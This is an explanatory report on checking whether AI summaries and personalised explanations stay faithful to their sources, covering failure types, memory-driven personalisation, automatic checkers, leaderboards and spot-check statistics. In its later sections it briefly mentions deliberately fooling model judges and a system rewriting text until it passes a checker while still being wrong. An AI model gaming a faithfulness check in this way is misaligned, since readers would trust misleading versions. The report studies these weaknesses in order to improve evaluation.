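# Checking whether AI summaries and personalised explanations are faithful to their sources

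## Faithfulness, personalisation and what a fixed text allows

People increasingly learn what a text says through large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They ask an assistant to summarise a report, put a medical letter into plain language, or explain an article they have not opened. Some browsers offer a summary of the news page on the screen. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) audited 41,331 such summaries from Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet, and puts the number of users in the millions.

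The *source* is the text that an AI system summarises, rewrites or explains. A *version* is any presentation of the source that the system produces, such as a summary, simplification, rewrite or explanation. People often read a version instead of the source to save work, so they depend on the two agreeing.

Readers of a printed summary have some protection because anyone can compare it with the source and object publicly if the two do not match. But AI assistants increasingly write a different version for each reader, and critics cannot object to a version that only its reader has seen. How much protection readers lose, and whether anything can replace it, depends first on what counts as a match between a summary and its source.

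### Faithful to the source, accurate about the world

A version is faithful when its claims match the source's, it states them as strongly as the source does, and it keeps the source's important points. It is factually accurate when its claims are true. A faithful summary of a mistaken article is therefore inaccurate, because it repeats the mistake. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists judged literature summaries by AI and by people. One complaint was that the AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but sometimes repeated wrong information from poor ones.

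A version can also be accurate but unfaithful. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article, about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, did not give the year of the election, but a model's summary correctly put it in 2016. Researchers in the field call content that the source does not support a "hallucination", and Maynez and colleagues call a true addition like this one a factual hallucination. They also distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the source, from extrinsic ones, which add information from outside it. Another summary contained an intrinsic hallucination when it called Goldsmith's likely rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations that their annotators found were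 wrong. That rate comes from 2020 models and is a poor guide to current ones, but the terms are still used. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, make a related distinction between contextual hallucinations, where a model fails to stick to a document it has been given, and parametric ones, which come from what the model learned in training.

As of 2020, researchers had not agreed on whether a version should be marked down for adding true information that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable where they make for a better summary, and they mention summaries for a particular audience as a case where background knowledge helps. Allowing true additions makes checking harder, because a checker cannot tell them from false ones by comparing the version with its source and has to investigate the facts separately.

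People can disagree even about the narrower question of what a source supports. Atasoy and colleagues gave two human adjudicators summaries on which the existing human labels and two language models had not all agreed. Working separately, the adjudicators agreed on 88% of these disputed cases in one test set and 83% in another. These were the hard cases, so the figures understate ordinary agreement, but part of any faithfulness score will always be a matter of opinion.

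### How a version fails

To illustrate the possible failures, suppose a trial gave 400 adults either a drug or a placebo. Within a year, 24% of those on the drug relapsed, compared with 30% of those on placebo. Serious side effects were also recorded, and 6% of the drug group had them, compared with 2% of the placebo group.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How it might look in a version of the invented trial |
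|---|---|---|
| Invented claim | The version adds something that the source lacks | "Patients on the drug also slept better." |
| Contradiction | The version conflicts with the source | "Serious side effects were equally rare in both groups." |
| Lost qualification | A claim survives without its limits | "The drug prevents relapse." |
| Omission | An important point is missing | The relapse figures, and nothing on side effects |
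| Skewed emphasis | True statements appear in misleading proportion | A paragraph on relapse, then half a line on side effects |

A version written for a patient might read, "The drug cut relapses by a fifth, and most people had no serious side effects." Both statements are true to the source, since relapses fell from 30% to 24% and 94% of people on the drug had no serious side effects. But the sentence omits that the risk of a serious side effect tripled, from 2% to 6%. Out of every 100 people on the drug, about six fewer relapsed and four more had serious side effects than on placebo, a trade that some patients would accept and others would refuse. The wording makes the omission worse, because "a fifth" sounds like more than six in a hundred and the harm is given no number.

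*Support* is the share of a version's claims that the source backs, and *coverage* is the share of the source's important points that the version conveys. The patient's version makes two claims and the trial backs both, so its support is 2/2, or 100%. But if the important points are the benefit and the added harm, its coverage is only 1/2. Software can estimate both ratios, but to measure coverage, someone must first decide which points are important, and a doctor and a patient may well choose different ones.

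Real versions go wrong in much the same ways. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) reports three main errors: confused dates, invented values, and tasks whose status the model misread. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had three language models summarise 200 registered clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers, and scored a sample on six dimensions: numerical accuracy, coverage of outcomes, risk and safety, statistical claims, unsupported claims, and selective reporting of favourable results. On a scale from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful), unsupported claims had the lowest mean, 1.55, while selective reporting averaged 2.71. These scores suggest that invention is a much bigger problem than slant, but they come from a single annotator and only 51 outputs. The trial record that the models worked from also had no separate field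 for adverse events, so a summary may have left out harms because the record listed none.

Omissions need particular scrutiny because readers can't see them in the text itself. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) had language models adapt 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. No omission changed an article's main idea, but the versions kept only about 75% of the points a researcher had marked as essential, and the missing points differed between audiences. A single word can also change the emphasis. A producer at a German public broadcaster told the team that "they opened their shops again" is neutral, whereas "they could open their shops again" leaves listeners wondering what had kept the shops shut.

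### What a fixed text allows

Suppose a hospital prints the sentence about the invented drug in a leaflet and gives every patient the same leaflet. The leaflet is a *shared artifact*, a fixed text that many people can read, quote, compare and correct in identical form. A pharmacist who suspects the sentence can quote it in a letter, and the recipient can find the same words in the leaflet. The pharmacist can also compare it with the trial paper or another hospital's leaflet, or reread it a month later, knowing more, and see something she missed. If a statistician spends an hour on the leaflet and finds the missing risk, that work benefits every patient who reads it. The hospital can reprint the leaflet and tell people who have the old one which line was misleading.

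A fixed text lets people find and correct errors after publication, though it is no more accurate to begin with. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) makes the general point that reliable collective outcomes depend more on people being able to find and correct errors than on nobody making any. The paper is about how populations of AI agents might do science, but it takes this principle from social epistemology, the study of how groups come to know things. It also proposes a record that keeps the fact of publication separate from a claim's current standing, and links each correction to the later work that relied on the mistake. Such links can only carry a correction if they lead to a definite text.

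Some fields identify the exact text under review. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) recommends that reviews record a stable identifier, the exact version of the manuscript with its checksum (a short code, computed from a file, that changes if the file does), the date, and what the reviewer checked. It also warns that publishing reviews makes correction auditable but does not make the reviews infallible.

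Fixed texts have their own faults. Many leaflets are never checked by a statistician, and an error that nobody catches reaches every reader. A text written for all patients may suit few of them, which is much of the appeal of personalised versions. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), a guide to designing AI systems that people can understand, adds that a shared account can come to be treated as the authorised interpretation. The case for the leaflet is that people can check it, which doesn't mean that they often do.

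### How assistants tailor a text

Two people who give an assistant the same trial paper and the same request may get different versions, partly because their *reader profiles* differ. A reader profile is whatever the system holds or assumes about a reader and uses to shape its output. It is one input to the *generator*, the full combination of model, instructions, retrieval, memory and settings that produces the version.

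Developers can personalise a model's output by adding a few lines of text to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. In the experiment behind *Tailored to you* (2026), the researchers added either summaries of a participant's earlier conversations or a description based on a survey, without changing the model itself. Developers can also train a model further on a person's data.

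Some of those lines come from the reader. *Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) lists four features that the big providers offer users: custom instructions, chat history, preset styles such as "concise", and personal details such as a name or an occupation. A nurse can write that she wants figures and no reassurance. It is harder for her to check whether the assistant complies because, as Clark and colleagues point out, users have had no practical way to test this.

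Stored memory needs less effort from the reader. Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, describes a memory that is on by default for individual plans and saves topics as the user chats. It leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from records donated by 80 ChatGPT users. The system had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request from the user. About half (52%) contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure over career decisions. The researchers got the 96% by searching users' messages for words such as "remember" and "save", and the 52% by having a language model sort the entries. Both figures are approximate, but 96% is high enough that even a large error would leave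 most entries created without a request.

Chat history and linked accounts add more information to the profile. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It can also use remembered details to word a web search, so personalisation may change the sources as well as the explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that Google began to offer something similar in January 2026, and Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* describes an opt-in feature that connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search.

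Models may also infer a user's background from nuances in the prompt and change their answers accordingly, which *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) calls implicit personalisation. These inferences are unreliable. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a test of how well models pick up preferences that users never state, accuracy was 48.9% when the preference fitted a common stereotype and 33.0% when it went against one. People who are unusual for their group are therefore the most likely to get a version meant for somebody else.

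So an assistant might give a pharmacist the figures for the invented drug, and give a patient whose past chats mention anxiety a softer sentence about side effects, even though nobody asked for different versions. Neither reader could easily find out why. OpenAI states that the list of memory sources under an answer may not show every factor that shaped it, and that the list is not included when a user shares the conversation by link. ChatGPT and Claude both let users run a chat without memory, which gives them a rough baseline for judging how memory affects their own answers, but not anyone else's.

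Personalisation on this scale is fairly new for people who study such systems from outside. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) reports that audits of ordinary search engines found rather little personalisation, which made results easy to compare across users. In the paper's own case study, AI agents were closer to social media feeds, and their output differed significantly from the baseline when they had information about a user.

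### Who can check what

The simplest case is *one published summary of one source*, such as the hospital leaflet. The patient, the trial's investigators, a journalist and a regulator can all compare the same text with the same paper. Any of them could find any of the five failures, and the hospital can correct the text for everyone at once.

Errors are harder to catch when an assistant produces many *private versions* of one shared source, each made for a single reader and seen by nobody else by default. Suppose a thousand patients each ask an assistant to explain the same trial paper. In principle, each can still check the explanation against the paper. But many of them asked for help because the paper was hard, so they are unlikely to notice that a row is missing from its table of side effects, and a fluent explanation doesn't show what it leaves out. In *Thinking Through Signs* (2026),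 two AI systems condensed academic texts without special instructions. The results were broadly accurate but didn't indicate which sentences were verbatim or which arguments and examples had been dropped. The trial's investigators would quickly spot the missing row, but they never see the explanations. Publishers have a similar problem. A manager at a German broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that journalists cannot read everything when there are "a thousand versions or a thousand users". If one patient does catch the error and objects, the assistant may correct it in that conversation, but the other 999 versions remain unchanged.

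Links from each version back to the evidence help, and *Understanding-First AI Engineering* recommends them, but it warns that privacy rules may keep some recipients from opening the linked evidence. Access to medical notes can be even more restricted. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes (products that write up a doctor's consultation), released all 618 of its verified findings with supporting quotations from the transcripts, but withheld the products' notes and names. Outsiders can rerun its method on a product they have access to, but cannot recompute its figures for the three it tested.

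The reader's check also fails for *private explanations that have no identifiable source*. A patient asks whether the drug is safe, and the assistant answers from its training, perhaps combined with web pages it does not name. Faithfulness is undefined here, rather than low, because there is no source text against which to compare the answer or identify omissions. A specialist could still judge the answer's factual accuracy if the patient showed it to her, but the patient alone would need to know the subject already or find the trial. Asking the assistant for its source may help, but a citation produced afterwards may not be where the answer came from. If the cited paper is real, the patient can at least ask for a summary of it and compare that summary with the paper.

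## Automatic comparison of a summary with its source

If the source is known, software can compare a summary with it in seconds, and nobody else has to read the summary. Automatic checks could therefore cover private summaries and personalised explanations that outside critics never see. But researchers built most of today's checkers to rank language models on public test sets. Whether a score helps a patient judge the one summary on her screen depends on how the checker works and what it counts.

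### Four methods

*Sentence-level entailment scoring* estimates whether the source entails each sentence of the version. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The statement that 24% of people on a drug relapsed entails that most did not relapse, but not that the drug works. The software splits the version into sentences and pairs each one with passages from the source. A model trained on labelled examples then estimates how likely each passage is to entail the sentence. The software keeps the best result for each sentence and combines these into one score. FactCC, an early system, estimated whether a source as a whole supported a summary. SummaC later worked sentence by sentence, which Atasoy and colleagues explain is a better fit for entailment models because they are trained on short texts.

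Matching against single passages can fail when the relevant evidence is spread across the source. The patient's version of the invented trial claims that the drug "cut relapses by a fifth". The trial report gives the figures 30% and 24% but doesn't state the reduction as a fifth, so the model has to calculate it. If the two figures are in different paragraphs, no single passage entails the claim. A passage can also appear to support a sentence fully when another passage ten pages later qualifies it.

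*Question answering* puts the same questions to both texts and compares the answers. QAGS, a system from 2020, generated its questions from the summary. A model might write "By how much did the drug reduce relapses?" from the patient's version. The answer is "a fifth" in that version and "from 30% to 24%" in the source, and the software has to recognise these as the same. Questions written from the patient's version can test only what it contains. Finding omissions requires questions written from the source, such as "How many people had serious side effects on the drug, and how many on placebo?" The trial report gives 6% and 2%, and the patient's version gives neither figure.

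*Claim splitting* checks a summary one claim at a time. A model splits the summary into short claims and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone (replacing "it" with "the drug", for example). A checker then compares each claim with the source. FActScore, from 2023, did this for biographies, using outside evidence instead of a single source text.

Splitting a claim into smaller ones shows where an error is, but it may not make the verdicts more accurate. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, had GPT-4.1 split the claims in their test sets before ten different checkers graded them. No checker's average score changed by more than half a point out of 100. Splitting can also separate a claim from its limits. "In adults followed for a year, the drug cut relapses" might become "the drug cut relapses" and "the trial followed adults for a year". The source supports both, but a reader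 who sees only the first wouldn't know about the one-year limit.

*Grading by a model judge* means using one language model to assess another's output. The judge receives the source, the version and an instruction. Atasoy and colleagues instructed their judges to look for information that the article did not support, give a reason, and copy out the first unsupported words. If a judge copied out any words, the summary counted as hallucinated. A capable judge can calculate that 24% is a fifth lower than 30%, and can draw on several passages at once. But its verdict depends on the instruction. The patient's version should pass under this instruction because it contains no unsupported information.

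The amount of text a judge grades at once can also affect how well its scores match human ratings. In *Faithfulness metric fusion*, Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) compared automatic scores with human ratings for summaries of conversations. When a judge gave the whole summary one mark on a five-point scale, the correlation with the human ratings was 0.164, which is close to no relation. When it marked each point in the summary separately and the researchers averaged the marks, the correlation rose to 0.465. The gap is large, although the comparison favours the second procedure because the human raters had also worked point by point.

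Real checkers often mix these methods, for example by splitting a version into claims and having a judge grade each one.

### Scoring the trial example

The verdicts from any of these methods can be used to calculate two scores. Support is the share of the version's claims that the source backs, and coverage is the share of the source's important points that the version conveys. Suppose a hospital accepts a version only if it scores at least 90% on both. The patient's version passes on support because the source backs both of its claims, but it fails on coverage, at 50%, because it leaves out one of the source's two important points, the rise in serious side effects.

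Support is easy to inflate because its denominator is the number of claims in the version. Suppose another version contains one true claim and one false one, so its support is 50%. Adding eight true but trivial claims, such as that the trial had a placebo group, raises support to 9 ÷ 10 = 90%, and the version can now pass with the false claim still in it. Cutting claims can also raise support. A version that says only "The trial compared a drug with a placebo" has 100% support.

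A coverage score depends on which points are listed as important, so readers can learn very little from it without seeing the list. If a statistician adds the trial's size and length to the list, the score for the patient's version falls to 1 ÷ 4. If the drug's marketing department lists only the benefit, the score rises to 1 ÷ 1 and the version passes.

Some tests include a rough guard against empty answers. FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark, or standard test set, in which models answer requests about a supplied document. In the original design (Google DeepMind, 2024), a judge first rejected responses that failed to address the user's request, and the remaining responses were then checked for whether the document supported them. This stops a model from scoring well by writing next to nothing. But the patient's version does address the question of what the trial found, so it might well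 pass.

### How well the checkers perform

Si and colleagues built FaithLens, a small checker model with 8 billion parameters. Given a source and a claim, it produces a verdict and a short explanation. They had the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 write explanations for labelled training examples, and discarded every example on which DeepSeek's verdict differed from the existing label. They then trained FaithLens further, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict.

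FaithLens was tested on 12 sets of labelled claims drawn from summaries, answers to questions and other tasks. The measure, macro-F1, combines the share of a checker's warnings that are right with the share of real errors it finds. It does the same for the claims the checker clears, then averages the two results. A checker that calls every claim faithful therefore scores badly, even if most claims are faithful. FaithLens averaged 86.4 out of 100, GPT-5.2 averaged 86.1, and the older GPT-4o averaged 76.1. The 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 means little, but a small model that matches a large one makes frequent checking much cheaper.

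The test conditions favoured all the checkers. Si and colleagues used cleaned-up test sets because earlier researchers had found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label. Removing these examples makes the comparison between checkers fairer, but real summaries contain many ambiguous sentences. FaithLens's lowest score, 79.0, was on a set of news summaries that each compress a whole article into one sentence.

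A macro-F1 score of 86 can make a checker seem more reliable than it is. Macro-F1 is not an error rate, but suppose that a checker catches 86% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 14% of supported ones. If 50 out of 1,000 claims are unsupported, the checker finds 43 and misses seven. It also wrongly flags 133 of the 950 supported claims, so about three-quarters of its 176 warnings are false. A reader who gets that many false warnings may stop looking at the warnings.

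Combining several checkers has done little to improve the checking of summaries. Malin and colleagues combined five kinds of measure: shared words, similarity of meaning, exact matches, diagrams of the relations between people and things in each text, and model judges. An algorithm weighted the measures to match human ratings, with 100 human-judged samples in each domain. On samples held back for testing, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.659 to 0.795 for long answers to questions, but only from 0.578 to 0.581 for summaries of conversations. The combined score for summaries therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in the human ratings. The best single measure for summaries also compared each point with a summary that a person had already written, and no such summary exists for a private version.

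### The leaderboards

Two public rankings apply such checkers to current language models. Vectara, which sells tools for answering questions from documents, gives each model a set of unpublished articles to summarise. Its detector, HHEM, scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published rate covers only the articles that the model summarised. According to DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the test uses more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words, and Vectara last updated the ranking in May 2026. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, a vendor's blog post and so a weak source, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%, which would mean that about one summary in eight failed.

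*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% (± 2.1 points) on FACTS Grounding. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists GPT-5 at 69.6%, so the two were level. On questions they had to answer from memory, Gemini scored 76.4% and GPT-5 scored 55.8%. Gemini therefore knew more but was no better at sticking to a document, which fits the distinction between faithfulness and factual accuracy. Both results date from 2025, and both companies have released newer models since.

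The two rankings imply failure rates of about 12% and 31%, but these can't be compared directly because the rankings measure different things. FACTS Grounding covers many kinds of request, and a response fails if it ignores the request or is not fully supported by the document. Vectara's detector applies a cut-off to summaries only. Neither figure is the chance that a given reader's summary is wrong, because that also depends on the source, the request and how the reader's assistant is set up.

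*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper about Vectara's work, cites limitations in current detection methods and introduces FaithJudge, a model judge that uses a collection of hallucinations people have already marked. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a model answers from documents it has looked up.) This ties the scores more closely to human judgement, so it is important to know how good that judgement is.

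### How reliable the human labels are

Developers usually validate a checker by comparing its verdicts with human labels. On the usual strict definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether people apply that rule when they give a whole summary a single label. If a three-sentence summary contains one false sentence, its sentences might be scored 1, 0 and 1. Under the strict rule, the summary gets the lowest of these scores, 0, and is unfaithful. Someone judging by overall impression gives it a score closer to the average, 0.67, and may call it faithful.

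In one study, five language models judged every sentence in four widely used benchmarks. The researchers then tested whether the human labels correlated better with the lowest sentence score or the average. The average did better for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two. For the largest model on the largest benchmark, the correlation was 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the minimum.

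Model errors could explain this pattern. One mistaken warning lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the average, so the minimum would match human labels less well even if people applied the strict rule perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how high a model's error rate would have to be to explain their result, and compared 492 of the models' sentence verdicts with a person's. All five models made too few errors to explain it. The researchers also looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence, and an annotator reread a sample of the flagged sentences.

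| Benchmark | Summaries | "Faithful" summaries in which all five models flagged a sentence | Flagged sentences that the annotator found unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval (summaries) | 20,000 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

Across the four benchmarks, 61 of the 78 reread sentences contained real errors. The sample is small, and no correlation in the main test exceeded 0.47, so averaging is far from a full explanation of how people label summaries. The result still casts doubt on ranking checkers by their agreement with people. If people give little weight to one bad sentence among several good ones, a checker can rank higher by doing the same.

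Atasoy and colleagues used two benchmarks with stricter labels. In SummEval, a summary counts as consistent only if all three experts gave it full marks. In QAGS-C, experts labelled each sentence separately, and one inconsistent sentence makes the whole summary count as inconsistent. When the two model judges, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both disagreed with the label, the human adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from QAGS-C and 55 of 63 from SummEval.

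Many of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels. But the adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they could see each model's reasons and the words it had picked out. A fluent explanation can persuade people, so a fairer test would have hidden the models' explanations. The adjudicators also reviewed only disputed cases, so if both models and the original label missed an error, the "corrected" benchmark still counts the summary as faithful.

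Both studies suggest that small differences between checkers are mostly noise. They also leave it unclear whether a checker's real accuracy is higher or lower than its score, because a checker can be marked wrong for finding an error that people missed, or right for missing one that they excused.

### What support scores miss

Even a checker with perfect labels could pass a summary that overstates its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than the original, such as a past-tense result about a study's participants rewritten as a present-tense statement about patients in general. Most of the models overgeneralised even when instructed to be accurate, and three (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA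 3.3 70B) did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human-written science summaries in a direct comparison.

Those models are now old, and the rates should not be applied to their successors, but this type of error is hard for any checker to catch. "The drug reduced relapses among 400 adults over a year" and "The drug reduces relapses" look almost alike, but the first does not entail the second, because the effect may not hold in children or last for five years. A strict checker should therefore fail the second sentence, while a lenient one will pass it because the drug, outcome and direction all match. Two checkers can then report quite different levels of support for the same text, depending on whether they treat the scope of a finding as part of the claim.

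Omission is harder still to detect when the source is a large collection of texts by different people. In its consultation on a national AI strategy, the Canadian government received more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people. It used language models to sort them, had people review the work at several stages, and drew on the output in its official report. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined how evenly two of the resulting six-sentence summaries, one on education and skills and the other on safety and public trust, reflected the submissions. Mahajan could do this as an outsider because the government had published both the submissions and the summaries.

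Mahajan used a model that turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. He compared each submission with each sentence of the summary and kept the best match:

c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of submission i, sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A high c(i) means at least one sentence of the summary resembles what person i wrote, so c(i) measures coverage of people rather than of points.

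The average was 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. Mahajan then replaced the six summary sentences with six randomly chosen submissions, repeated this 2,000 times, and got averages of 0.565 and 0.579. On this measure, the random submissions represented the public better than the official summary did. But they are written in the same everyday style as the other submissions, which gives them an advantage if embeddings pick up style as well as meaning.

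Mahajan also found that 76.7% of the key phrases in the education summary, and 83.3% of those in the trust summary, could be traced to submissions, but only 13.2% and 18.2% of the submissions' key phrases appeared in the summaries. The first pair of figures roughly measures support and the second roughly measures coverage. A support score alone would not show the gap between them. Mahajan calls the pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression", which seems too strong. Each summary had 30 key phrases and each set of submissions had more than 2,200, so a faithful six-sentence summary would also have left most of them out.

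Mahajan counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average, which came to 16.9% of respondents on education and 15.3% on trust. We learn little from these totals, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies below that line, but exclusion rates differed sharply between groups. Among 193 people whose responses expressed distrust of technology and its oversight, 88.1% were excluded, as were 78.6% of the 173 who criticised the way schools adopt technology. None of the 335 people who wrote about workforce skills were excluded. The same groups were also the worst covered when measured with two other embedding models.

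There are reasons for caution here too. A group of 304 people sceptical about AI in education had an exclusion rate of only 0.7%, so criticism alone did not keep people out. One sentence of the trust summary reports strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation, which suggests that some of the "excluded" doubters were mentioned in more official words. Mahajan acknowledges that rewording can lower the similarity even when the point has arguably survived, for example when someone writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession and the summary reports concerns about job displacement. He treats a low score as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of exclusion. Officials wrote the report with help from software, so the unevenness may come from either.

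The method is valuable when used in that way. A claim-by-claim check would probably have found little wrong with either summary, and would have given nobody a reason to go back to the 193 responses.

### From a high score to a faithful text

A trial paper runs to thousands of words, but researchers have tested many checkers on much shorter texts. The articles in SummEval average 359 words, and those in QAGS-C average 383. Doing well on them shows that a checker can find a fact on a single page. With a full paper, it may find support for "the drug was well tolerated" in the abstract and miss the table that contradicts it. Vectara's articles go up to 24,000 words, which is much more realistic, but the scores for long articles are reliable only if the detector can process them accurately. Long outputs are also harder to judge. In tests by Malin and colleagues, the best model judge's correlation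 with human ratings fell from 0.815 for short answers to 0.659 for long ones.

The writer and the judge may also share blind spots. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, note that model judges can be biased, especially when they share training data or a basic design with the model they grade. If the model that wrote the patient's version left out side effects as a minor detail, a judge with similar training may not notice the omission. FACTS Grounding originally averaged the verdicts of three judges from three companies to reduce this kind of bias, which should help with habits peculiar to one company's models but helps less with habits they all share. Malin and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that model judges in general tend to call texts faithful when they are not.

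Agreement between judges is therefore ambiguous evidence that they are right. Atasoy and colleagues' two models agreed on 91% of summaries in one benchmark and 94% in the other, more often than either agreed with the human labels. The adjudicators' decisions suggest that the models were often both right when they agreed. But nobody rechecked the summaries that both models and the human label called faithful, so the study cannot show how often the models agreed on a wrong answer.

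Model judges can also be fooled on purpose. Robertson and Koyejo altered texts to mislead the evaluation, and measured how often each method still ranked good material above bad. Model judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67, where guessing would score 0.5, while the researchers' own method stayed above 0.70. Their method asks a model whether two texts come from the same source, rather than which text is better. They show the model some true pairs and some shuffled ones, and the score is the share of true pairs it recognises plus the share of shuffled pairs it rejects, minus one. On this scale, guessing scores about 0 and always being right scores 1.

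The idea is appealing because it needs no reference answer, but it would not help the patient, because two assistants' summaries that both leave out the added risk would still match closely and clearly be about the same trial.

An average score doesn't reflect how serious each error is. Suppose a summary of the invented trial makes ten claims, and the only false one is that serious side effects were equally rare in both groups. Its support is 90%, the same as if its only error were the number of participants. The first error could lead someone to take a drug she would otherwise refuse, while the second would change nobody's mind. Reporting the lowest claim score instead of the average would show that something is wrong, but it would still treat the two errors alike, and Zhang and colleagues point out that a single false alarm can give a sound summary a bad score. To distinguish the two errors,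 somebody has to judge how much each claim matters, as they must when measuring coverage.

A low support score is a good reason to reread a version. A high score means invented claims are less likely, especially if the source is short and the checker and the writer come from different developers. But it is little help in detecting omissions or changes in emphasis, and whether it helps detect lost qualifications depends on how strict the checker is.

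### Checking every private version

Despite these limits, an imperfect check on every version may be more useful than a careful check on almost none. A statistician who can spend an hour on a hospital leaflet doesn't have time to do the same for each of a thousand private explanations, and patients may not be willing to send them to her. Software can check them all equally thoroughly before the patients read them, without any outsider seeing the patients' medical questions.

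Automatic checking costs little. Si and colleagues put the cost of running FaithLens on 1,200 test samples at $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. At those prices, checking ten claims in each of a thousand explanations would cost less than a dollar with FaithLens and about $130 with GPT-5.2. Real costs would be higher because a full trial paper is longer than most test documents, but even at ten times the price, FaithLens would cost less than a cent per explanation.

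This reply largely succeeds for invented claims and contradictions. If a checker catches most of the unsupported claims in a thousand explanations, it will prevent far more harm than occasional spot-checks could. False alarms are also less of a problem when software handles them, for instance by having the assistant rewrite a flagged sentence and checking it again. But a system that keeps rewriting until the text passes will sometimes produce wording that passes and is still wrong. The remaining errors will also be alike, because a single checker that handles relative risks badly, for example, will let the same misleading sentence through to everyone, whereas a thousand human readers would miss different things.

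Checking coverage could also take little effort if people did part of the work. The investigators who ran the trial could list the points that any summary must convey, and software could then look for those points in every private version. For the invented trial, the list needs only two lines, one for the relapses and one for the serious side effects, and the patient's version would fail on the second. The same list would serve every reader, and the investigators would need to update it only if the paper changed.

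But nobody has written such a list for most of the letters, contracts and articles that people paste into an assistant. A model can write the list instead, but if it treats the side effects as too minor for the summary, it may well leave them off the list too.

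## Spot-checks by readers and experts

A person with both the source and the AI's version can compare them without any software and decide for herself which points matter. Few people have time to check everything, so in practice she will check a sample, and what she can learn depends on how she chooses it.

### Checking in both directions

In a sound spot-check, the checker numbers the claims in the AI summary or explanation, picks some at random and traces each one to the source passage it came from. She also reads the text around that passage, because the limits of a finding may be stated a paragraph away. Random selection matters because people left to choose will pick claims that look odd, and a false claim in fluent prose may not look odd. Someone who only wants to catch errors may do better to go straight to the figures and doses, but she will learn little about the claims she skipped.

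The checker then works from the source. She lists its important points, preferably before she reads the version, so that the version's emphasis doesn't influence her list. She then looks in the version for a random sample of these points, or for all of them if the list is short.

Without this second half, she can't reliably find omissions. If a version of the invented trial gives only the relapse figures, every claim she draws from it will match the relapse results. With the patient's version, she might find the omission by chance, since checking "most people had no serious side effects" leads her to the table row that contains the added risk. Claims drawn from the version let her estimate support, but she has to draw from the source to estimate coverage.

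### What a small sample misses

Suppose a version makes 20 claims, two of them are wrong, and the checker traces five at random. The chance that her first claim is a correct one is 18/20. If it is, the chance for the second is 17/19, and so on:

18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18 × 15/17 × 14/16 = 210/380 ≈ 0.55

If two of the 20 claims in a text are false, a reader who checks five at random against the source will find no errors about 55% of the time. For a 90% chance of finding at least one error, she would have to check 14 claims, at which point it would be reasonable to check the other six too.

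A hospital choosing an assistant has a different question, which is how often the assistant gets claims wrong across all the versions it writes. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

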